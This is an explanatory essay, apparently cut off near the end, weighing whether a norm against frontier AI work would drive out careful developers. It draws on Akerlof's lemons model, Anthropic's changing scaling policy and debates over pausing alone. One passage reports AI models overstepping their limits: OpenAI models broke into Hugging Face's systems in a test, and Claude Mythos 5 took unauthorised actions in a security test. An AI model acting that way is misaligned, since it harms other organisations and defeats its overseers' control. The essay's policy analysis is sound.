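# Would a norm against frontier AI leave the field to reckless developers?

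## What the worry says

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of surpassing them. Few organisations do this work. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin named four top companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows closed models in the top four places on one capability index on 1 September 2026 and open models in the next four. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail by about four months on average. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier as of 3 December,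 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because the leading companies sometimes hold models back. For example, Anthropic described its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 while it was still unreleased, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Some people want work on frontier AI to become disreputable, so that companies stop and researchers refuse the jobs. A common objection is that only careful developers would follow the norm, which would leave the most powerful systems to the developers least likely to manage the risk. Careful and reckless developers differ here in how much time and revenue they give up to lower risk.

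### Norms, laws and treaties

A norm is a shared expectation about what is acceptable, and people enforce it by disapproving of those who break it. Stigma is that disapproval when it is directed at particular people or firms. A state can enforce a law by fining or imprisoning even people who don't care about disapproval. A treaty binds the governments that join it, which then have to make their own companies comply. The worry arises because a norm, unlike a law, does little to restrain developers who don't care about disapproval.

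Disapproval can still do a lot of damage to an industry. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, Miller (2023) described four ways it might slow work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). Talented people would leave for fields that aren't seen as evil. Investors would add AI to the industries that ethical funds exclude. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, banking and legal services would avoid working with AI companies. And legislators would find bans easier to pass, as Miller thinks they did with human cloning after it became stigmatised in the 1990s.

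Miller argues that norms and laws reinforce each other, and that the norm tends to come first. So the worry applies mostly to the period after people come to disapprove of frontier AI but before a binding rule exists. No one knows how long that period would last.

### Two public statements

No settled norm against frontier AI exists, but two public statements come close to expressing one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk, organised both.

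The first is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Developers were to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, but no leading developer paused. The request was narrower than many people thought. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not call for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on sale.

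The second statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, followed on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It is a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The organisers' pages give different signature counts, ranging from about 71,000 to 134,000.

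Signatories do not quite agree on what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

The 2023 signatories wanted a pause that covered every key actor, and the 2025 signatories want a prohibition, which sounds like a job for governments. Strictly speaking, neither group asked for a norm. But the 2025 organisers also write that they want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A norm needs common knowledge because people who privately disapprove of something seldom act on their disapproval until they know that others share it. The worry is about what happens if the disapproval spreads but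 the prohibition doesn't follow.

### Used cars and adverse selection

Economists call it adverse selection when the terms of taking part drive out the better participants and keep the worse ones. The standard model comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), a paper about used cars. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon", American slang for a bad car, but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

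Suppose there are five used cars, worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000 to their owners. Buyers value each car at 40% more than its owner does, so all five should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they offer what the average car on the market is worth to them.

| Round | Cars on offer (value to owner) | Average | Buyers offer | Owner who withdraws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
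| 1 | $2,000 to $10,000 | $6,000 | $8,400 | $10,000 car |
| 2 | $2,000 to $8,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 car |
| 3 | $2,000 to $6,000 | $4,000 | $5,600 | $6,000 car |
| 4 | $2,000 and $4,000 | $3,000 | $4,200 | nobody |

The three best cars leave the market, and average quality halves. In Akerlof's own version, where the whole market collapses, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and buyers value a car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price p (up to 2), only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. Buyers would pay at most 3/2 × p/2, or three quarters of p, for such a car. That is less than p, so no cars sell at any price.

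Akerlof applies the same reasoning to medical insurance for people over 65. As the premium rises, the healthier applicants decide it isn't worth paying, and the insurer is left with the sicker ones.

A general stigma on frontier AI work applies to every developer, just as the average price applies to every car. It most affects developers who care about public opinion and risk. If they are also the careful ones, their departure makes the remaining field more reckless on average.

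The analogy breaks in several places, though, and some of the breaks matter for the conclusion.

In Akerlof's used-car market, hidden quality determines which sellers leave. Among AI developers, it would be how much disapproval and risk matter to them, which outsiders can at least partly observe from companies' published safety policies and behavior. Akerlof draws a related distinction between lemons and Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. Both sides of a trade can presumably tell good coins from bad, but the bad ones win because the exchange rate treats them as equal. A stigma that falls equally on every frontier developer looks more like Gresham's law than like the car market. Better information helps a used-car buyer, but a blanket stigma would keep driving out careful developers even if everyone knew who they were. To avoid this, its supporters would have to disapprove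 of some developers more than others, or get a rule that binds them all.

Caring about disapproval is also a different trait from caring about risk. Miller observes that researchers in long-stigmatised fields, such as behaviour genetics, have become self-selected for disagreeableness, intellectual courage and emotional stability, none of which is recklessness. A norm might drive out vain engineers who never think about catastrophe and keep stubborn ones who worry about it a great deal. The worry is only as strong as the correlation between the two traits, which is an empirical question.

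One AI developer's withdrawal wouldn't automatically push out the next, as happens in the car market, where each withdrawal lowers the next offer and so drives out the next-best car. If one large AI company stopped, its customers would presumably move to the others, making it more profitable for them to stay. But disapproval might also fall harder on the remaining companies once the respectable ones had gone, which would give them a reason to leave.

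Finally, the worst case in Akerlof's model is a market in which nothing sells, but supporters of the norm hope for the equivalent outcome, in which nobody builds frontier AI. If enough developers leave the field, the total danger could fall even if those who remain are more reckless on average.

### The chain of premises

Set out in full, the worry has five premises:

1. Careful developers comply with the norm.
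2. Reckless developers do not.
3. The reckless developers can reach the frontier without the careful ones.
4. Once there, they build less safely than the careful ones would have.
5. The delay that the norm buys does not make up for the difference.

The argument works only if all five conditions hold. If careful developers ignore the norm, it achieves nothing, but it also does no harm of this kind. If reckless developers comply too, the norm's supporters get what they wanted. If reckless developers can't reach the frontier, it stays roughly where careful developers left it. And if reckless developers turn out to build about as safely as careful ones would have, the norm changes only who builds the systems.

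People most often leave the last premise unstated. Some deny that there would be any delay to weigh. In *Risk of AI deceleration*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that the proposed measures won't slow progress at all: "it will just change where the progress occurs and who is in control". The evidence on who is near the frontier doesn't support a claim that strong. By Raschka's count, Moonshot would need about three months to catch up if it kept up its pace and every leading company froze its public models today. That would be a short delay, but it could be longer, because Moonshot might slow down with nobody ahead to learn from.

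Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, describes this worry in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its published policy for managing catastrophic risk from its models. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more responsible developers could no longer carry out safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

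People often confuse the worry with the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. Martin and Axios both describe the AI companies' position this way. But a prisoner's dilemma can trap two identical companies, while adverse selection requires some companies to be more careful than others. The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If competition is so fierce that no company will ever stop alone, then a norm cannot drive out the careful ones, and the first premise is false.

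### Companies, researchers and countries

The chain can apply to companies, their employees or countries. The essayist Scott Alexander uses the label "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA) for the view that developers should stop even if others continue. His definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has a separate part for each of these three groups.

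For companies the chain runs as described above.

Applied to individual researchers, the worry is that the careful ones resign and the company carries on with whoever is left. The company is already at the frontier and keeps its computers, money and existing models, so its ability to get there is hardly in question. The effect on safety depends on whether the people who left were making its work safer and whether the company can replace them. Miller expects departures on a much larger scale. AI researchers are used to high status and have little experience of being hated, so Miller thinks most of them might move to other well-paid branches of computing. That many departures would slow the work regardless of who stayed.

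The worry can also be about countries, where a government that shares the norm restricts frontier AI by law and other governments don't. The law binds careful and reckless companies alike, so the selection is between countries rather than among companies within one. This makes AI more dangerous only if developers abroad are less careful than those at home, which is a separate question from whether anyone wants those countries to be ahead.

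### Who counts as reckless

People who raise this worry differ on who the reckless developers are. In the commercial version, these are rival firms that have fewer scruples or are simply further behind. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, that safety measures take money and time, which a company can spare only while it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. On this account, recklessness comes largely from a company's position in the race, and a careful company that lost its lead might start to behave like the rest.

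In another version of the worry, the reckless developers are those under other governments. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear that if the US slows down alone, it will lose its lead to China, whose open-weight models are catching up. This fear is about who leads, so expecting those developers to build less carefully would also require evidence about how they behave.

In a third version of the worry, the reckless developers are rogue groups such as terrorists or criminals. They are clearly reckless, but they seem the least likely to reach the frontier themselves, since the 2023 letter's organisers thought only "a very small pool" of actors could train such systems. They can still download an open-weight model that is a few months behind, so this version is much more about who can use powerful models than about who builds them.

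In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to sorting developers into good and bad. He argues that plans for the good developers to race ahead of the bad ones all assume that we are the good guys, and that the other side usually believes the same of itself with about as much reason. He has some sympathy for the open-weight labs, in China and elsewhere, that others treat as the threat. A company's opinion of its own caution is therefore weak evidence of how careful it is, and so is the country where it is based. Better evidence would be how much time or revenue each developer has given up to make its models safer. Buterin's argument doesn't refute the worry, since some developers may well be more careful than others, whatever they believe about themselves.

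## Why AI companies say they must stay at the frontier

AI companies have argued for about a decade that they shouldn't leave frontier AI to others. They give five main reasons: powerful AI is coming anyway, safety research needs the most capable models, a successful company can influence its rivals and governments, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and the benefits are too large to give up. Companies tend to offer these reasons together, but they rest on different assumptions, and some don't depend on other developers being reckless.

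### OpenAI in 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. The email came out through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

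A month later Altman emailed Musk a plan, which the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reproduced in *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The lab would aim to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

Altman argued that nobody can prevent AI, so what matters is who builds it first. But he didn't say that Google would build it less carefully. In February 2016, Musk wrote that he feared Google's AI lab, DeepMind, because he thought it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and that no one company or person should control it, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI". Musk seems to have worried about who would hold the power at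 least as much as about how carefully they would build AI. The emails show that the founders feared a rival, but they contain no comparison of anyone's safety practices, so they are weak evidence that the developers who carry on despite a norm would be reckless.

The founders did discuss reckless developers once, after a correspondent warned Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might make AI more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, explained that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and progress is very sudden once it comes, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He agreed that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but nobody in the exchange proposed that it build less.

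### Anthropic's case for frontier research

Anthropic, whose founders included researchers who had led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3, added a different argument. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two weeks before the open letter calling for a pause, the company wrote that it exists largely because safety researchers need to work on frontier models, a reason that doesn't depend on beating other developers.

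Anthropic gave four reasons for staying at the frontier. Some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI (in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles), work only on large models. Researchers are trying to protect people from future models, so they need to see how safety methods change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expected that to require using large models.

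This looks more like an argument for having access to frontier models than for building them. Anthropic answered in a footnote that researchers need more than ordinary customer access to study a model's internal workings or retrain it, so it has to develop models itself. That was a good answer in 2023, but it's weaker now that anyone can download an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier and do both kinds of work on it. Still, companies at the frontier would be the first to see a danger that appears only in the newest models, and a few months could matter a lot when progress is fast.

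The argument also assumes that somebody will keep building more capable models, which is why researchers need to prepare for them. If every developer stopped, safety researchers would still have plenty to do on existing models.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, and it described balancing this risk against the need for frontier models as central to its strategy. At the time, it generally didn't publish research that would make models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing anything. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

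Anthropic also described circumstances in which it would want development to stop. It thought making AI safe might be easy, hard but achievable, or essentially impossible. If it was impossible, Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from developing dangerous AI. If it was nearly impossible, the response might include halting AI progress while researchers worked on safety. But Anthropic warned that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot", and that an impossible problem might look easy until very powerful systems existed. A company that plans to stop when the evidence is clear could therefore learn too late that it should stop.

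### The promise to pause

*Core views* ended its discussion of frontier research with a plan for Anthropic to commit to building models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic published that commitment in September 2023 as the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website.

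The early versions matched levels of capability with safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for instance, set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to protect the model against misuse and its weights, the trained parameters, against theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

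If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would first try temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights, though it thought it would rarely have to go that far. It also promised not to train equally capable or stronger models until the weights had the required security, even if its safeguards against misuse were still unfinished by then. Staff would compare each new model with the dangerous one during training, and Anthropic would pause if the new model was at least as capable.

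The promise had an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent. From the second version, the exception applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. The worry about reckless developers was therefore part of Anthropic's policy well before 2026, but only as a reason for an exception to the promise.

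### What replaced it

Anthropic dropped the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, because it worried that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The passage giving this reason is essentially unchanged in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. In both versions, Anthropic calls this situation "likely enough that we want to prepare for it", so it gave up the promise over a situation it expected but had not yet seen.

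The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. At certain thresholds, a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe. For some capabilities, this would probably require security good enough to resist well-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

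Anthropic does make some commitments that depend on its rivals' behaviour. Its two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
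| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the rivals' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| One rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No commitment to delay |

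The last row doesn't appear in Anthropic's policy. It covers the case left over after the other three, which is the one people have in mind when they worry about reckless developers. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to. In an April update to its policy page, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

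The commitment in the first row is limited too. Pausing uses up Anthropic's lead, and once the lead is gone, Anthropic no longer has to wait. If the nearest rival was three months behind and kept up its pace, the commitment would require a pause of about three months at most.

As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals did less. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise it only if rivals do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models and internal safeguards, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Doubt about rivals used to be a reason for Anthropic to keep its promise, but now it means the promise to match them might never take effect.

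### The explanations from inside Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME. Futurism quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a longer passage, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Kaplan says Anthropic will do as well as its competitors or better if all of them are transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk. But he says it makes no sense for Anthropic to give up its research and lose relevance while others go ahead and Anthropic isn't "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem".

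That last condition matters a lot. A company that follows its rivals may add little risk, because similar models already exist, but one that builds the most capable model in the world adds something new, and its rivals may learn from it. Mowshowitz makes the related point that under the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only after a rival had reached a dangerous threshold or was about to, but it is now willing to reach the threshold first.

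Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave other reasons, which would apply at least in part even to a company with no reckless rivals. He didn't yet work at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, and he thinks making them so rigid was a mistake. As Williams and Freund summarise one of his arguments, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky also argues that nobody knows enough about future AI to choose binding commitments wisely, and that the highest levels of security aren't currently achievable.

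Karnofsky thinks competition rules out a promise to pause alone. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and wouldn't reciprocate. He doesn't name them. He also thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but that Anthropic can't specify them well enough in advance to commit itself. If he is right about those companies, a careful developer can't fix the problem by offering to stop if the others do. Governments, or some other means, would have to make the unwilling companies comply.

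### The critics

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts more of this reasoning than his tone suggests. He thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before a dangerous model forced it to, and says it isn't obviously bad for a company to refuse to let someone "potentially dumber and riskier" get there first. His main complaint is that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on.

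There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic presented its policy as more binding than it was. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version of the policy, concedes that in 2023 and 2024 the company and many of its staff presented the commitments as much more binding than they turned out to be. He says that he and others showed poor judgement in doing so and deserve criticism for it.

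Mowshowitz expects the change to do harm beyond Anthropic. If companies can drop a safety commitment when it becomes hard to keep, other companies and governments have less reason to trust the next one, and careful developers will find it harder to coordinate. He also fears that companies will use "you should see one of the other guys" as an excuse for going ahead, however dangerous that is. He thinks a company promises little if it promises only to be as responsible as its least responsible major rival, though he expects Anthropic to do considerably better than that.

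Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first, then became more positive. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they agree that the collective action problem is real.

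They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused when the promise required it, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more about its risks. They prefer the third option. They also think a company with Anthropic's view of the problem should be pushing harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

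The developer with the best-known promise to pause withdrew it before ever having to carry it out. This counts against the worry's first premise, that careful developers would comply with a norm against frontier AI. A norm backed only by disapproval would have to stop a company that had already decided that stopping alone would make things worse.

### What other companies have written and said

Other developers have also tied their safeguards to their rivals' behaviour. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

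Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations took similar ones, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. OpenAI's clause resembles the exception in Anthropic's second version, since OpenAI can relax its requirements only after a rival does something dangerous. Google DeepMind's is closer to Anthropic's third version, because it takes other companies' behaviour into account from the start. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival is the most useful of these for preventing a race to the bottom, although a company could meet it by being only slightly more careful than a very careless developer.

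The companies' leaders have said similar things. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, both suggested around the time of Anthropic's change that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators stepping in. In 2015, Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI at all. Musk didn't argue for stopping either, saying in 2016 that developers should proceed with caution and spread the power widely.

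By the summer of 2026, several of these people were asking for help to slow down. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The letter is consistent with Kaplan's objection in February to Anthropic stopping alone, because it called for a way to slow everyone.

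The two companies also stopped some work without waiting for such a mechanism. Nolan writes that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Both companies were responding to failures of their own models. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for a few weeks without first getting its rivals to agree, but they don't show whether it could stop for a year.

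### The race to the top

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how a company that stays at the frontier partly to influence others could do so. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition then pushes the others to copy them. He insists that the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

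When a company publishes a technique for making models safer, its rivals can use it too. Amodei also thinks detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee AI companies better.

Recruitment influences other companies less directly. Amodei says that many of the people who joined Anthropic did so because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he reports, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Altman had noticed the same hiring advantage in December 2015, when DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers for OpenAI's first employees. He told Musk that the staff felt great and were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

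Amodei's account is first-hand, but he has an obvious interest in its being true, and he leaves X unnamed. Whether rivals have become safer in this way has to be checked against evidence. The mechanism is plausible, at least for some safeguards. Rivals can easily copy a published technique, and they can copy a safety report with some staff time and embarrassment. They are less likely to copy a practice that causes months of delay or sacrifices a large share of revenue, because a rival that declines to copy it gains customers. Anthropic's own commitment to match better safeguards applies only where the cost is similar or lower. The race to the top may therefore work best on measures that even fairly reckless developers would accept, and least well on the more burdensome ones that separate careful developers from reckless ones.

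The race to the top also works through people the companies compete to attract. A developer that recruits from a different pool, or gives its models away, has less reason to care what Anthropic's new employees say about it. For such cases, Amodei also wants democratic governments to help control the pace of development, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

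Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the theory. A leading company can pull the others upwards more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has handled this imperfectly and made many mistakes, but that it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. In a footnote he adds that a company can still set an example from behind the frontier, though less powerfully. This matters for anyone who wants careful companies to slow down, because if Anthropic could keep much of its influence from second or third place, then influence is a reason to stay close to the frontier but not to lead.

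A general stigma on frontier work would interfere with the race to the top. If good researchers refused to join any frontier company, none of them could tell Anthropic's rivals that they had chosen it for its safety practices. But they could still tell every company, including Anthropic, what would change their minds. Amodei's story is evidence that AI companies respond to what recruits think of them, and supporters of the norm are relying on that too. The two sides disagree about whether researchers have more influence by joining the best frontier company or by refusing to join any.

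### Stopping alone and stopping together

Amodei also opposes stopping for reasons unrelated to influence. He considers a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does want the industry to slow down enough to get through this period safely.

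The five reasons look quite different once the question is whether everyone should stop.

| Reason for staying | Would it still apply if every developer stopped? | Does it assume that others are less careful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful AI is coming anyway | No | Yes, or that they would misuse the power |
| Safety research needs frontier models | No, existing models would do | Partly: others would have to do less of this research, or do it worse |
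| Success buys influence | No | Yes, or there would be little to improve |
| Authoritarian states must not get there first | No, if they stopped too | No, it concerns who holds power |
| The benefits are large | Yes | No |

Of the four reasons, only the benefits of AI count directly against a halt that covered every developer, because patients would wait longer for treatments no matter who stopped. Amodei, a former biologist who joined the field hoping to speed up medical research, plainly takes this delay seriously. The other three are mostly reasons not to stop alone. A company could believe all four and still support a binding limit on every developer if it thought one was achievable. Amodei thinks a full stop is not achievable, which is a judgement about politics and enforcement more than about AI.

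The companies' argument about authoritarian states concerns how those governments would use AI, not how carefully their developers would build it. An authoritarian government might build AI very carefully and then use it to entrench its power.

Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and all five reasons support doing what their investors would want anyway. The reasons, including Sutskever's point about unscrupulous developers and Anthropic's point about studying large models, would be just as good or bad if nobody stood to profit. But because the companies do stand to profit, their confidence in these reasons shouldn't persuade anyone else, particularly on whether their rivals are worse than they are.

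## The argument that stopping alone helps the least careful

People who don't speak for an AI company have also argued that careful developers shouldn't stop on their own. Two did so in 2023, in the months after the open letter calling for a pause.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, expected any realistic pause to cover only some countries, because a country would gain so much by staying out. Illegal labs would start up inside the pausing countries and use computers abroad to avoid detection, presumably with less concern for safety than legal labs. The least safety-conscious researchers would join labs in countries that hadn't paused, and could do so remotely. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily while they had the chance, and their progress would limit how long the pause could last.

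Belrose was writing about a law. A norm gives people less reason to hide or move, since anyone who doesn't mind disapproval can carry on openly, so her prediction about illegal labs matters less here than her prediction that the least cautious people would end up where nobody restrained them. She also thought a pause would damage safety research by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. That would happen even if every country joined.

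Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, made a version of this argument while at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He was married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause at once, but he worried about a partial pause. One kind he described closely resembles a norm. If regulation had enough loopholes to work as an "honor system", the people most concerned about risk might drop out of AI development while the less concerned raced ahead. Protective measures would then fall even further behind capabilities.

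Karnofsky guessed that a US law against training runs larger than the biggest of the day would probably do good, even before other countries joined, if the public broadly supported it, because it would signal how serious the danger was. He guessed that an unevenly enforced executive order, which the next president might well cancel, would do harm. A norm is weakly enforced, like the order, but a very widely shared one might send the same signal as the law.

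### What Alexander means by SURA

Scott Alexander gave the fullest version of the argument in "Against SURA", a post from early November 2026. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin quote its central passages. Mowshowitz disagrees with the post but summarises it as he thinks Alexander would.

Alexander defines SURA as the idea that the only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He applies it to people and organisations that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious problem. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, SURA has three planks:

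- **Companies** that are convinced of the problem must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them.
- **Employees** who are convinced of it should quit, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- **Countries** that are convinced of it should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to continue. Alexander's example is a future United States that has come round to this view while China carries on.

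The words about having no plan exclude anyone who would stop first and start again if nobody followed. For this reason, Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea of stopping alone.

Someone can also accept one plank and reject another. They might think an AI company should stop and still want its alignment researchers to stay until it does. A norm against frontier AI would put pressure on companies and employees, as the first two planks do. The third would require a law.

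According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander believes SURA has become the consensus among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that took up AI risk early. Reckless developers probably aren't listening to this advice, and if Alexander is right, the people who hear it most often are also the most likely to follow it.

### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander sorts the alternatives into two groups. Plan A covers every strategy that works towards a global pause, and Plan C covers everything else.

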